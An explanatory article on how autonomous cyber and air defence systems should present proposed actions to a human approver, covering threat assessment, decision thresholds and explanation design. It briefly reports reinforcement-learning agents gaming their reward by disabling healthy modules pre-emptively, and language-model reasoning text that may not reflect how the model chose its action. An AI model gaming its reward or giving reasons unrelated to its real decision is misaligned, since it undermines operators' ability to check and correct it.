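# How an Autonomous Defence System Explains a Proposed Action to the Person Who Must Approve It

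## Asking a person before an autonomous defence acts

An autonomous defence system is a machine or program that detects a threat and chooses a protective action by itself. Some guard computer networks, including those inside vehicles and ships, and respond to an intrusion by disconnecting a hijacked device or deleting hostile software. Others guard a ship or a stretch of airspace against aircraft and missiles, with responses that range from a radio warning to a shot. Some systems are allowed to act at once, while others must first send an approval request to a person, called the operator. The request states the proposed action and a reason for it, and the operator decides whether to approve it.

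Most current security tools inspect traffic, raise alarms and perhaps quarantine a suspect file, after which human analysts work out the response and the repair. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes an agent that plans and executes a response of several steps, calling it "a doer, not merely a watcher". *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) found no such system in operational use as of June 2023. Much of the evidence on the network side comes from simulations and design documents.

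### From detection to execution

In 2016 NATO set up a research group on software agents that would fight hostile software aboard military vehicles, vessels and drones. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's design, which developers in different countries could use as a common plan.

The agent collects data from itself and the machine it guards, then compares the data with patterns it has learned. If it finds a troubling match, a planner draws up one or more possible responses. A selector ranks them by factors such as cost, risk and time to take effect, removes whatever does not fit the situation and adds precautions. The agent then carries out the chosen response, checking whether each step worked and adjusting the remaining steps.

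When a person must approve the action, the sequence is detection, threat assessment, choice of action, request, decision and execution. The sequence is the same in air defence, where radar detects an aircraft, the system assesses it and selects a response, an officer receives the proposal and decides, and the ship acts or holds back. The threat assessment is the system's internal estimate of what is happening, how likely it is to be hostile and how much harm it could do. The system has already fixed both this assessment and its preferred action by the time the request arrives, and the operator can examine the assessment only as far as the request conveys it.

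### How a system learns what to do

Designers can write the rules for choosing an action by hand, but much recent research on network defence uses reinforcement learning. A program tries actions in a simulated environment, receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each result, and adjusts itself over many trials to earn higher rewards. The rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it observes is called its policy. If the reward is poorly designed, the program can learn a harmful policy. Lohn and colleagues give the example of a program whose only goal is to keep malware off every system, which it could achieve by switching all the systems off.

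A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text of its own. It can put another program's assessment into sentences, and it can also choose the defensive actions itself. The company Tulpa tried the second use on a simulated network, according to the *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), an account of British defence research by Frazer-Nash, the engineering firm that led much of it. Tulpa's team of language models scored −125.4 on average, against −273 for a reinforcement-learning agent (scores nearer zero are better), but the models often chose unpredictable or inappropriate actions.

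### A convoy and an aircraft

In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues describe Co-Decyber, a set of cooperating learned agents that defend a simulated military convoy. The convoy is moving cargo from a rear base to a forward one, with a crewed vehicle leading and an automated one following its path. Inside each vehicle, plug-in modules for navigation, satellite positioning, media and other functions exchange messages over a shared network, which does not authenticate the modules by default.

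An insider at the rear base hijacks one module and uses it to send false position messages. The satellite receiver works normally, because the false data enter later, in the traffic between modules. The navigation module's estimate drifts from the vehicle's true position, and the convoy ends up where the attacker chose.

The defence must first block the false messages, for example by filtering them or by closing the hijacked module's network port or cutting that module's power. It must then reset the navigation module. In the more realistic version of the scenario, the navigation module rejects any position too far from its current estimate, which normally keeps out noise. Once false messages have pulled the estimate off course, it rejects true positions too, so blocking alone does not bring the vehicle back. Resetting first would not help either, because the false messages would corrupt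 the new estimate.

Co-Decyber's reward depends only on whether and how each vehicle arrives: 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with it, 2 for arriving without it and 0 for not arriving. Cheah and colleagues call these numbers arbitrary for now. There is no penalty for disabling a healthy module, and one of the first behaviours the agents learned was to disable modules at the start, before any attack could begin. The developers plan to add a reward for keeping the vehicle's systems available.

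In one test, an agent that isolates modules worked alongside another that resets navigation. Together they earned the full 5 points for a single vehicle, except when the attack came from GPS0, one of the two satellite-positioning modules. The isolating agent then cut off the distance sensor instead of the hijacked module, and the reward was 0. The resetting agent had simply learned to reset navigation whatever it observed.

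Co-Decyber acts without asking anyone, and these results come from simulation. If it needed approval before blocking or resetting anything, the nearest person to ask would be the driver of the lead vehicle. Cheah and colleagues point out that the first line of defence in such settings is usually someone like that driver, who has no cybersecurity expertise, is concentrating on something else and may already be overloaded.

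In the other example, an unidentified aircraft is approaching a ship. The ship's radar keeps a track, which is a running record of the aircraft's position, course and speed. The ship's defence system proposes a response, and an officer must approve or reject it. Unlike the driver, the officer is trained for this kind of decision. The officer judges aircraft from cues, which are single observed facts, such as altitude, that raise or lower the assessed threat.

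### Requests, alerts and reports

The driver might receive any of three messages about the same event. "Module GPS1 is sending suspicious positions" is an alert. It leaves the driver to work out what to do, which a driver without security training cannot be expected to manage. "The defence blocked GPS1 and reset navigation at 14:02" is a report after the event, when the driver has nothing left to decide. An approval request would read more like this: "GPS1 is sending positions that do not match the vehicle's movement. Block it and reset navigation?" The system has found a response, and the driver can still stop it.

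The experts whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted these systems to log their decisions and the reasons for them, so that people could later check whether the actions were lawful and proportionate. Such a log helps to correct the next decision, but it doesn't help a convoy that has already lost a working module.

### What happens if the operator says nothing

Under approval by consent, the system acts only if the operator says yes, while under approval by veto it acts unless the operator says no in time. Some systems act without approval, and the operator learns of the action afterwards or not at all. Consent and veto lead to different outcomes only when the operator does not answer in time. If the driver is too busy to answer, the false messages keep steering the convoy under consent, while under veto the block and reset go ahead even if the detector was wrong. In the aircraft example,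 if the officer does not answer, the system could attack a civilian flight under veto or let a hostile aircraft through under consent.

One system can use all three arrangements for different actions. Lohn and colleagues suggest that the degree of autonomy could depend on how complex an action is and how much damage a mistake would do. A defence might then filter one message stream without asking but need a person's approval before wiping a computer.

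In one case in the NATO design, an agent asks for approval but can act without it. The agent notices an application behaving suspiciously in a sandbox, a sealed-off area for testing software, and asks its command node, which may be a human controller or another machine, whether to delete it. If an authenticated order comes back, the agent checks whether it can carry the order out. If it can, it confirms this, acts, and reports the result. If it cannot, it explains why. If no answer comes, the agent decides for itself. Kott and colleagues require the agent to give reasons when it cannot carry out an order or when an action fails, but their sample question about the application includes no reason for deleting it.

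*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) gives purely illustrative times for a similar sequence. The agent detects a possible intruder and contacts its command node at 0.22 seconds. At 3 seconds it has received no reply and turns to two neighbouring agents. It stops waiting for them at 10 seconds, and at 12 seconds it blocks or redirects the intruder's traffic. Because the detection is uncertain, the agent steers the suspect program into a honeypot, a decoy where defenders can watch an attacker. The agent thus takes a milder action when it is uncertain and gets no reply, which is a sensible default where such an action exists.

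### Why ask at all

Asking takes time, and Kott thinks events in a network move too fast for a person to intervene usefully. The first reason to ask anyway is that the system may have misread the situation. Cheah and colleagues note that an emergency-brake signal is always an anomaly but not always an attack. Observations on a network can also be incomplete, or false because an attacker has planted them. De Lucia and colleagues propose that an agent defer to a human analyst when its confidence in a detection is low to moderate. That rule catches an error only if the system's confidence drops when it is wrong. A policy may show no such drop when it responds to an attack from GPS0 by shutting off the distance sensor, but a person who read the proposal might well question how that sensor was related to the attack.

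The action can also hurt the side it is meant to protect. Kott and colleagues accept that their agent may "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or destroy data, and they weigh this against the death or destruction that an enemy could cause if the agent did not act. In a vehicle, a filter that stops engine-control messages is itself a danger. Kott compares the agent to a robot that its makers must equip with a chain saw. Human defenders work under limits for the same reason. Lohn and colleagues observe that they rarely have full authority to take risky steps, such as stopping a service, without further approval.

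The operator may also know things the system cannot sense. The NATO agent monitors computers and message traffic, and Kott and colleagues expressly leave it to other systems or people to notice when the vehicle itself behaves oddly. A driver can see that the road signs do not match the map, or may know that the commander ordered a detour an hour ago, in which case a position that looks wrong would be correct. On the ship, the officer may have heard over the radio that a friendly aircraft is returning with a faulty identification set.

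Only the last of these reasons depends on knowledge the driver is sure to have. To catch a misreading or foresee damage, the driver needs to know what GPS1 does and what the vehicle loses without it. Kott and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a vehicle's crew to have the skill or time for cyber defence. The driver cannot make these judgements if the request leaves out what GPS1 does and what losing it would mean.

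### How the person came back in

The programmes that produced these designs aimed to build systems that could work without an operator. The NATO group wanted agents that could work alone because it expected an enemy to jam communications and cyber experts to be scarce on the battlefield. It did require that a human controller be able to observe, direct and modify the agent "when a need arises and circumstances permit", but it assumed the agent could not count on such contact.

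The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which included Co-Decyber and ran for four years to March 2025. The aim was military platforms that defend and repair themselves, with agents able to respond "without human intervention", according to Dstl's tender document, the *RCloud Tasking Form* (2021). In September 2021, Frazer-Nash won a related contract for work on cyber-defence decisions by several agents at once. The notice on Contracts Finder (2021), the government's procurement site, does not name the programme. The research it describes covered how machine agents interact with each other and excluded how humans interact with them.

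Frazer-Nash went on to contract out more than 100 research tasks worth over £20 million, still aiming for what it calls "Full Auto" cyber defence. Several of the later tasks nevertheless gave a person a role again. The company Advai built an agent that recommends defensive actions to a human user. Exalens worked on a "cyber first aid" agent that can either trigger containment steps or recommend them, in understandable form, to a non-expert operator, who is in much the same position as the convoy driver. Tulpa interviewed military users and built a console on which they could manage agents at different levels of autonomy.

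According to Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), the purpose of that work was to find out how different modes of autonomy could build trust and encourage people to adopt the technology. Trust is a weaker aim than good decisions, because an operator who trusts a system too much will also approve its mistakes. In July 2025 Dstl commissioned a two-year successor, Autonomous Defensive Cyber. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) describes the subject of the new project as cyber situational awareness, to support human users or future human-AI teams.

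## What the machine's threat assessment contains

The threat assessment inside an autonomous defence system can be a probability calculated from cues, a learned policy that assigns a value to each action, or the working text that a language model generates. The system has to draw the reason in its approval request from this assessment. A probability calculation can show how much weight each cue had. A learned policy may contain no statement about the threat, and a language model writes sentences that look like reasons but may not match how it chose the action.

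### A probability built from cues

An explicit model represents a suspected cause separately from its signs. *ALARMS* (2012) describes a cockpit warning system that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Two instruments can each raise an alert when an aircraft strays from its altitude. The diagram shows the deviation as the cause of the alerts, and the system works backwards from the alerts to calculate the probability of a deviation. That probability rises with one alert and rises further with a second.

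*A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) applies the same kind of model to air defence because it can handle imperfect observations. Britain's cyber-defence programme also built several of these models. Frazer-Nash lists one that fills in missing or conflicting information about a network, one that predicts a suspicious user's next action, and one that scores how malicious the next step of an attack will be.

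These calculations rest on Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Odds of 1 to 19 mean one attack for every 19 occasions without one, a probability of 0.05. Each cue has a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing it during an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it when there is no attack. The rule is:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this convoy example are invented. The odds of an attack on the convoy's navigation start at 1 to 19. The media module then sends a position message, which is not one of its functions. Cheah and colleagues at first expected an attacker to choose this module, because it is easy to hijack and connects to the rest of the vehicle. If such a message appears in 60% of attacks and 3% of ordinary periods, its likelihood ratio is 20. The two satellite-positioning modules, GPS0 and GPS1, also report different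 positions for the vehicle. If that happens in 40% of attacks and 10% of ordinary periods, the ratio is 4. The odds become 1 × 20 × 4 to 19, or 80 to 19, so the probability of an attack is 80/99, about 0.81.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which gives each cue a contribution of its own. In base 2, one unit doubles the odds:

| Item | Factor | Contribution (log base 2) |
|---|---|---|
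| Starting odds | 1/19 | −4.25 |
| Position message from the media module | 20 | +4.32 |
| GPS0 and GPS1 disagree | 4 | +2.00 |
| Total | 80/19 | +2.07 |

The media module's message counts for a little over twice as much as the disagreement. The starting odds count for almost as much as the message, but in the other direction. If attacks were much rarer, with starting odds of 1 to 999, the same two cues would give a probability of 0.07. A request that listed the cues without the starting odds would omit a large part of the calculation.

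Multiplying the ratios assumes that the cues are independent of each other, both when an attack is under way and when it isn't. That assumption can fail if, for example, a faulty software update makes the media module publish positions and also makes the GPS modules disagree. The disagreement would then add little evidence, because the fault that produced the message would usually produce the disagreement too. If the disagreement's ratio, given the message, fell to 1, the odds would be 20 to 19 and the probability 0.51. A Bayesian network can include the faulty update as a shared cause, but only if its designers thought of it.

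Real cues also vary in strength. A five-metre gap between two position estimates is weaker evidence of false positioning data than a 500-metre gap. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes that drones flying together compare their satellite positions with the geometry of the swarm. A function then converts the size of each mismatch into a probability that someone is feeding the drone false positions.

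### Scores that only look like probabilities

*Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes simple measures that air-defence systems often use to rank aircraft. The most basic is a flag raised when an aircraft enters a prohibited zone or abruptly changes speed. A flag cannot rank one suspicious aircraft above another, so the systems also use scores between 0 and 1. One score measures how directly an aircraft is heading for what the system defends. It is 1 for an aircraft flying straight at it, 0.5 for a course 60 degrees off, and 0 for an aircraft flying away.

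An airliner whose route passes over the ship would score 1 on this measure, so a score of 0.81 does not mean an 81% chance of attack. Roux and van Vuuren also multiply each score by the priority of the asset under threat and add up the results. An aircraft that scores 0.9 against a radar station with priority 0.7 and 0.2 against a bridge with priority 0.3 has a total of 0.69. This total combines the aircraft's behaviour with the importance of what it might hit, and an explanation can separate the two only if the system has kept the individual scores and priorities.

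Roux and van Vuuren also propose a true probability, an estimate of the chance that an aircraft will attack or destroy a given asset. Calculating it requires knowledge of the enemy's weapons and tactics, which is hard to get. They therefore suggest running all these measures side by side and letting the operator switch off any that lack reliable data.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes a method that assesses an aircraft's type and behaviour separately and combines them only in the last step. A military helicopter counts as hostile only if it is attacking, while an airliner behaving like an attacker still counts as a potential threat. The officer on the ship could therefore learn whether the system was reacting to the aircraft's type or its behaviour.

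### From belief to action

A probability of 0.81 does not settle what to do. Let p be the probability of an attack, C the cost of acting when there is no attack, and L the loss that the action averts when there is one. Acting brings an expected cost of (1 − p)C and averts an expected loss of pL. It is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that keeping the convoy on its route has a value of 10. Blocking the media module by mistake does a harm of 2 on the same scale, because the crew loses the module's other functions. The threshold for blocking is therefore 2/12, or 0.17, and at a probability of 0.81 blocking is clearly justified. Stopping the convoy by mistake does a harm of 50, because it leaves the vehicles standing in the open. The threshold for stopping is 50/60, or 0.83, so stopping is not justified, though one more cue with a likelihood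 ratio of only 1.2 would raise the probability above that threshold.

The rule assumes that the action works. In the convoy, blocking works only if the navigation module is also reset, so the 10 points belong to the two steps together. If several actions pass their thresholds, the system must also compare how much each would gain.

The costs change with the surroundings. Cambridge Consultants' *Pioneering AI cyberattack response for the UK military*, a page by the company that built Co-Decyber, describes a vehicle under cyberattack in the middle of a busy junction, where braking hard may be more dangerous than driving on. The evidence of an attack is the same there as on an empty road, but C is much higher. Costs can also come from connections that an outsider would not suspect. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues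 (2024) imagine a light on a vehicle that blinks oddly, perhaps because an attacker is using it to send out data. Shutting down the computer that controls the light could disable other parts and crash the vehicle.

### Action values without a stated threat

A program trained by reinforcement learning can choose well without calculating p, C or L. Many such programs learn action values. The value of an action in a given situation is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the program takes that action and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less. The program takes the action with the highest value.

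Training corrects these estimates gradually. Suppose the value of isolating GPS1 is 3, and a run in which the program isolates it ends with the full 5 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 3 + 0.1 × (5 − 3), or 3.2. For a step in the middle of a run, the program replaces the final result in this calculation with the sum of any immediate reward and the best value available in the next situation.

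Simple programs keep the values in a table, with a cell for every pair of situation and action. Larger ones use a neural network to estimate them. Madsen and colleagues trained both kinds in simulation to defend an uncrewed military ground vehicle, then ran them on the real vehicle. The agent observed whether parts such as the brake and the generator were on or off. A simulated attack changed the state of one part at random, and the agent had to change it back. The experiment assumed that something else had already detected the attack. If the brake has come on, releasing it earns the same reward whether an attacker or a faulty relay applied it, so nothing in the training teaches the policy to distinguish the two.

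Co-Decyber's agents work in a similar way. A simulated detector sends each agent messages about suspected attacks, and the agent's network turns them into action values. Cheah and colleagues write that the network does not explicitly calculate the state of the world, which is instead "implicit" in the policy. The network has a second output called "situation assessment", but it predicts the total reward at the end of the run. An attack would lower that prediction, and so would anything else that delayed the convoy or made it lose its cargo.

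The agent that resets navigation whatever it observes takes the right action during an attack, but it would do the same if there were no attack. Some of the other agents learned to do nothing because their partners had disabled the module before the attack could begin, so their inaction was not a judgement that the convoy was safe.

Action values also omit information about what the program expects to happen. Under Co-Decyber's rewards, a value of 4 could mean a 100% chance of arriving late with the cargo, or an 80% chance of arriving on time with it (worth 5) and a 20% chance of never arriving (worth 0). *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves the general point with a small decision problem in which two different routes both lead to a reward of 2. The value at the start is 2 either way, so nobody can work out from it which route the agent will follow.

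Their remedy is to have the program learn a "belief map" alongside the action values during training. The map estimates how often each later situation will occur after a given action. Multiplying its entries by their rewards and adding them up gives the action value, so the two always agree. In a blackjack test, a badly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early, and its map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. The agreement is mathematically guaranteed for programs that use tables with all entries starting at zero, but not for neural networks like Co-Decyber's, although Yau and colleagues found that the method worked well with networks in practice. A map for the convoy would contain future positions and arrivals, but it would contain attacks only if the designers had made "under attack" one of the situations that the program distinguishes.

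### Reading a policy's neurons

A policy might still form something like a belief inside its neural network, even though it never outputs one. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons linked to particular movements in the networks that control simulated robots and vehicles. They recorded every neuron's activity over many runs, along with measures of movement such as speed and turning rate. For each measure, they picked the neuron whose pattern of fast and slow changes matched it most closely. Then they forced that neuron's output up or down to see whether the movement changed. This step is important because a match in the recordings could be a coincidence. By forcing neurons in this way, they could make a two-legged robot that had trained only to move forward crouch and flip backwards.

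Cambridge Consultants spent four months trying policy dissection on agents that defend computer networks. Frazer-Nash reports that the technique did not transfer immediately, but that it partly showed what a policy registers about its environment and which action follows. The team extracted neuron activity from throughout the policy's neural network, inferred from it how the policy had registered the state of the environment, and measured how much different neurons mattered for different actions.

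Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, notes that neurons in the network's later layers do not encode every observation, because the network discards "unimportant" ones. Revell asks whether it keeps everything the policy needs. Some loss is expected. If isolating the module that the detector names earns full points at any speed, training does not encourage the network to retain the vehicle's speed. The estimated likelihood of an attack could be lost for the same reason.

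The British results are also weaker evidence than the robot experiments. Revell illustrates them with correlations between neurons and single observations. A correlation shows that the information was present in the network, but not that it determined the action. In a second phase, Cambridge Consultants trained a separate network to convert neuron activity into labelled reasons. A label such as "suspected denial of service" comes from that separate network and may correspond to nothing in the policy that chose the action.

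### A language model's working text

A language model can write out its reasoning before it chooses a defensive action, and this text may include a description of the threat, the trade-offs and a proposed action. Tulpa used separate models for detection, prediction, criticism and action, so one model described the attack and another chose the response.

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a model a written description of a simulated network. They also gave it a structured line of reasoning to follow, covering points such as how critical each computer was and whether it showed suspicious activity. This raised the model's average reward by about 35% over an earlier prompt. A program then searched the model's answer for a permitted action. If it found none, it chose the permitted action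 closest in meaning to the answer, which might not be the one the text had argued for.

A policy with only 64,910 parameters (adjustable numbers) then learned to copy the choices of the model, which has eight billion, using only the recommended actions. The small policy outperformed an agent trained only on rewards, but it produced no text. A developer who distils a language model in this way to make it fast enough for a vehicle loses the written assessment.

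Where the text is available, it may not reflect a calculation. A model can write that an attack is "about 80% likely" without having combined any likelihood ratios. It can also describe a situation correctly and then choose an action that doesn't fit the description. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a language model through a small maze in which it had to fetch a key and open a door. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it.

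To find out when the model settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues cut off its working text at many points and made it choose immediately. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the text announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). The text still influenced the choice. When they transplanted the opening of one decision's text into another, the forced move followed the transplanted text. The experiment used a single model and a maze much simpler than a network under attack, but it suggests that an approval request should not present the whole text as a record of deliberation, since much of it may come after the choice.

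### The same probability, different proposals

Suppose two systems guard identical convoys and each estimates the probability of an attack at 0.81. One proposes to block the media module, reset navigation and keep driving, while the other proposes to stop the convoy. Both proposals can follow correctly from the same assessment, so the difference does not show that either system assessed the evidence incorrectly.

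The first system uses the values given above. The designers of the second expect the false route to lead into an ambush and doubt that a reset would work in time, so they assign stopping a value of 30 instead of 10. This lowers the threshold for stopping from 0.83 to 50/80, or 0.63. Stopping then has an expected net gain of about 15, compared with about 8 for blocking and resetting. A driver who knows that friendly troops hold the road ahead could reject the second proposal without disputing the probability of 0.81. If the request gave only that probability, the driver could not tell that the proposal assumed an ambush.

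In a learned policy, the reward takes the place of these costs, sometimes with unintended results. Co-Decyber cannot yet stop a vehicle, though its developers plan to add braking. Suppose stopping always made a vehicle late but saved its cargo, and a real attack would otherwise keep it from arriving. Under the present rewards, a false alarm would lose 1 point, the difference between 5 and 4, while a justified stop would gain 4. The threshold would be 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A policy that learned these rewards perfectly would stop the convoy at a probability far below the 0.83 in the worked example, and the threshold would not appear as a number anywhere in the policy.

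The company Roke made such trade-offs more visible by training agents both to defend a network and to keep its critical functions running. According to Frazer-Nash, the training produces a set of policies that balance these two objectives differently. A person or another program must then choose among them according to the mission's priorities, so two ships with the same software could respond differently to the same intrusion if their commanders had set different priorities.

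## What an operator needs to be told

In an approval request, a reason is a fact, an estimate or a priority that favours the proposed action over an alternative. "GPS0 and GPS1 disagree" is a fact, an attack probability of 0.81 is an estimate, and "the cargo must arrive today" is a priority. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research from philosophy and psychology, reports that people explain each other's deliberate acts in a similar way, by citing the beliefs, desires and values that led to them. In a defence system, the threat assessment takes the place of the belief, and the penalties or rewards set by the designers replace the desires and values.

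Miller also separates explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from justification, which describes why the decision is good. The operator needs a justification to judge the action and an explanation to notice a mistake in how the system arrived at it. Miller notes that if the aim is only to win a person's trust, a less likely explanation may work better because it is more convincing. A request written only to win trust would therefore defeat the purpose of asking the operator for approval.

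### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

To justify a particular action, the system must give evidence of a threat and also explain what the action would achieve, what its drawbacks would be and what else the system could do. If an aircraft sends no identification signal, the officer has reason to be suspicious, but the missing signal supports sending a radio warning, turning away and firing a missile equally well.

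The convoy figures show how far the two can come apart. The probability of an attack was 80/99, or about 0.81. Both blocking (with a reset) and stopping would avert a loss of 10, while a mistaken block would cost 2 and a mistaken stop 50. The expected net gains are:

block and reset: 80/99 × 10 − 19/99 × 2 = 7.7

stop the convoy: 80/99 × 10 − 19/99 × 50 = −1.5

do nothing: 0

Blocking beats doing nothing because an attack is likely. It beats stopping by 19/99 × (50 − 2) = 9.2, which is the probability of a false alarm times the extra loss that stopping would then cause. Both actions bring the same benefit in a real attack, so that benefit doesn't affect the comparison. If new evidence raised the probability of an attack to 0.95, the case for acting would grow stronger, but blocking's advantage over stopping would shrink to 0.05 × 48 = 2.4. A longer list of suspicious messages would therefore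 not help a driver who wonders why the convoy is still moving.

### Why this action rather than another

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?" Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil, the outcome the person expected or had in mind. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

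Miller concludes from the research that people want contrastive explanations and find complete ones too demanding. A contrastive explanation is also often easier to produce, because it needs only the differences between two cases. Two complete explanations side by side would still leave the person to find those differences. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, dispute that every question implies a contrast. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, though they agree that unexpected events usually prompt contrastive questions.

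An operator who receives an approval request hasn't asked a question yet, so the system's designers have to guess the foil, the alternative that the operator would compare with the proposed action. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on explaining the plans of robots and other agents, counts as a foil any plan that would make sense given what the person believes about the system. A short message cannot rule out every such plan, so the sensible choice is whatever a person in that role would otherwise do. The driver would probably keep driving, and the ship's officer may keep watching the aircraft. A foil of simply "not doing it" may be too broad, since the philosopher Peter Lipton argues, as Miller reports, that explaining why something was done rather than not done amounts to listing every cause.

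People also expect an explanation to pick out one or two causes from many, and they usually find causes more satisfying than statistics. "Sending positions is not one of the media module's functions" explains the suspicion better than "95% of such messages come from attackers". The operator still needs some idea of the probability, because the decision depends on it.

### How naval officers judge an aircraft

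In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. A year earlier, the USS Stark had failed to recognise a real threat. The US Navy responded by researching displays to support decisions under stress. Later versions of the resulting prototype listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, but experienced officers thought the method of ranking threats was too simple. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises the studies that followed, which examined how officers themselves assess an aircraft.

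The participants were Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles. The studies found 18 cues in use, although a participant typically used only 6 to 13 of them for a given aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often participants used it and how early they looked at it. Six stood out, in this order:

1. origin, the country the aircraft probably came from
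2. the identification signal, which an aircraft's equipment sends to show that it is friendly or perhaps neutral
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. closeness to a known commercial air route
6. radar signature, the emissions that reveal what kind of radar the aircraft carries

The other twelve included speed, course, distance, recent manoeuvres and whether the aircraft carried weapons.

Officers first formed an idea of what the aircraft was, such as an airliner or a military jet, then compared the cues with what they expected of that type. Liebhaber and Feher call this set of expectations a template. It contains the relevant cues, a normal range for each and a starting threat rating. The better an aircraft fitted its template, the lower the threat rating it received.

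When the data conflicted with the template, participants showed no sign of switching to another one. In about 36% of these cases they explained the odd observation away, by attributing it to another cause or guessing at the aircraft's intent. They also reacted more to particular cues than to the overall pattern. A single unexpected value among the six critical cues was often enough to change the rating.

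An officer who has decided that the aircraft is an airliner may therefore read a request as more information about an airliner. The request should state what type of aircraft the system has assumed and what does not fit that assumption. Liebhaber and Feher did not test whether this would make officers change templates or study how templates form.

They used these findings to build a rule-based algorithm that rates each aircraft's threat from 1 (low) to 7 (high). It checks the six critical cues first and stops if they all match the template. If one does not match, it checks further cues until the fit recovers or no cues remain. Each cue's value raises or lowers the rating. For example, a speed of 250 knots near a coast adds 0.2 to the rating, and 500 knots adds 1.8.

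The algorithm's ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced participants at 0.708, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, so the two sets of ratings shared about half of their variation. The reported p-value of 0.022 implies about ten pairs of ratings, so the estimate is probably imprecise. An algorithm modelled on officers' habits may also copy their mistakes, so its agreement with them does not show that its ratings are correct. It did rate enemy aircraft higher than friendly ones, as the officers did.

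### Evidence for and against

Liebhaber and Feher based their guidelines for a display on their findings, along with earlier interviews and comments from officers. When an officer selects an aircraft, a window should open beside it on the map with the threat rating, its history and a full list of the cues that the algorithm uses, in order of importance. Raw values, such as "speed 230 knots", go in the middle. Bars to the left show how much each cue raised the rating, and bars to the right show how much each lowered it. A separate list ranks all the aircraft by threat.

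The officer can use the history and the ranking to answer contrastive questions that the cues for one aircraft cannot settle. The history shows why the system flags the aircraft as a threat now but did not two minutes ago. The ranking helps to show why it flags this aircraft and not its neighbour.

Suppose the unidentified aircraft is 30 nautical miles from the ship and closing, and its template starts at a rating of 3.5. The example below simply adds up the effects on that rating. Only the effect of speed comes from Liebhaber and Feher, and the others are invented.

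| Raises the rating | Cue and observed value | Lowers the rating |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | Origin: coast of a hostile country | |
| +0.8 | Identification signal: none | |
| | Intelligence: no attack expected | −0.4 |
| +0.6 | Altitude: 9,000 feet and descending | |
| | Air route: inside a commercial route | −1.0 |
| | Radar signature: weather radar | −0.8 |
| +0.2 | Speed: 250 knots | |

The rating is 3.9, close to the middle of the scale. It would be 6.1 if it were based on the left-hand column alone. A request that gave only the supporting evidence would make a doubtful case look clear, even if every statement in it were true.

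The raw values let the officer use what they already know. For example, "9,000 feet and descending" may remind the officer of a nearby airport, while "Altitude: +0.6" gives them nothing to check. An officer who has heard that a friendly aircraft is returning with a faulty identification set can discount the missing signal, lowering the rating to 3.1. Seeing the size of each effect also helps keep the officer from relying too heavily on the first few cues.

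The officers wanted the rating expressed as high, medium or low. They thought a number would suggest more precision than a judgement of threat can have, and that three levels were enough. Words suit a score such as 3.9, which has no natural unit. They work less well when the system has a real probability and the decision is close. In the convoy, 0.81 and 0.84 would both count as high, but only the second would justify stopping. The request to the driver could still use words and add that the decision was close.

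People prefer selective explanations, which seems to conflict with showing them a full list of cues. Liebhaber and Feher's design handles this with two versions of the window. The small one shows the aircraft's number, type, bearing and threat history, and the officer can expand it to see all the evidence. For an approval request, the small version leaves out too much, because an officer in a hurry could approve an action without seeing any of the evidence against it.

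The display also covers only the threat assessment. Even a perfect account of why the aircraft is a threat would not explain to the officer why the ship should fire instead of radioing the aircraft. The guidelines are also weaker as evidence because several rest on officers' stated preferences, and Liebhaber and Feher note that the design still needed a usability study.

### What the system expects to happen

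Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, add the action and its expected results. They start from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the parts of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Their model applies these steps to what a person needs to know about an automated agent:

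- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects: the likely outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both.

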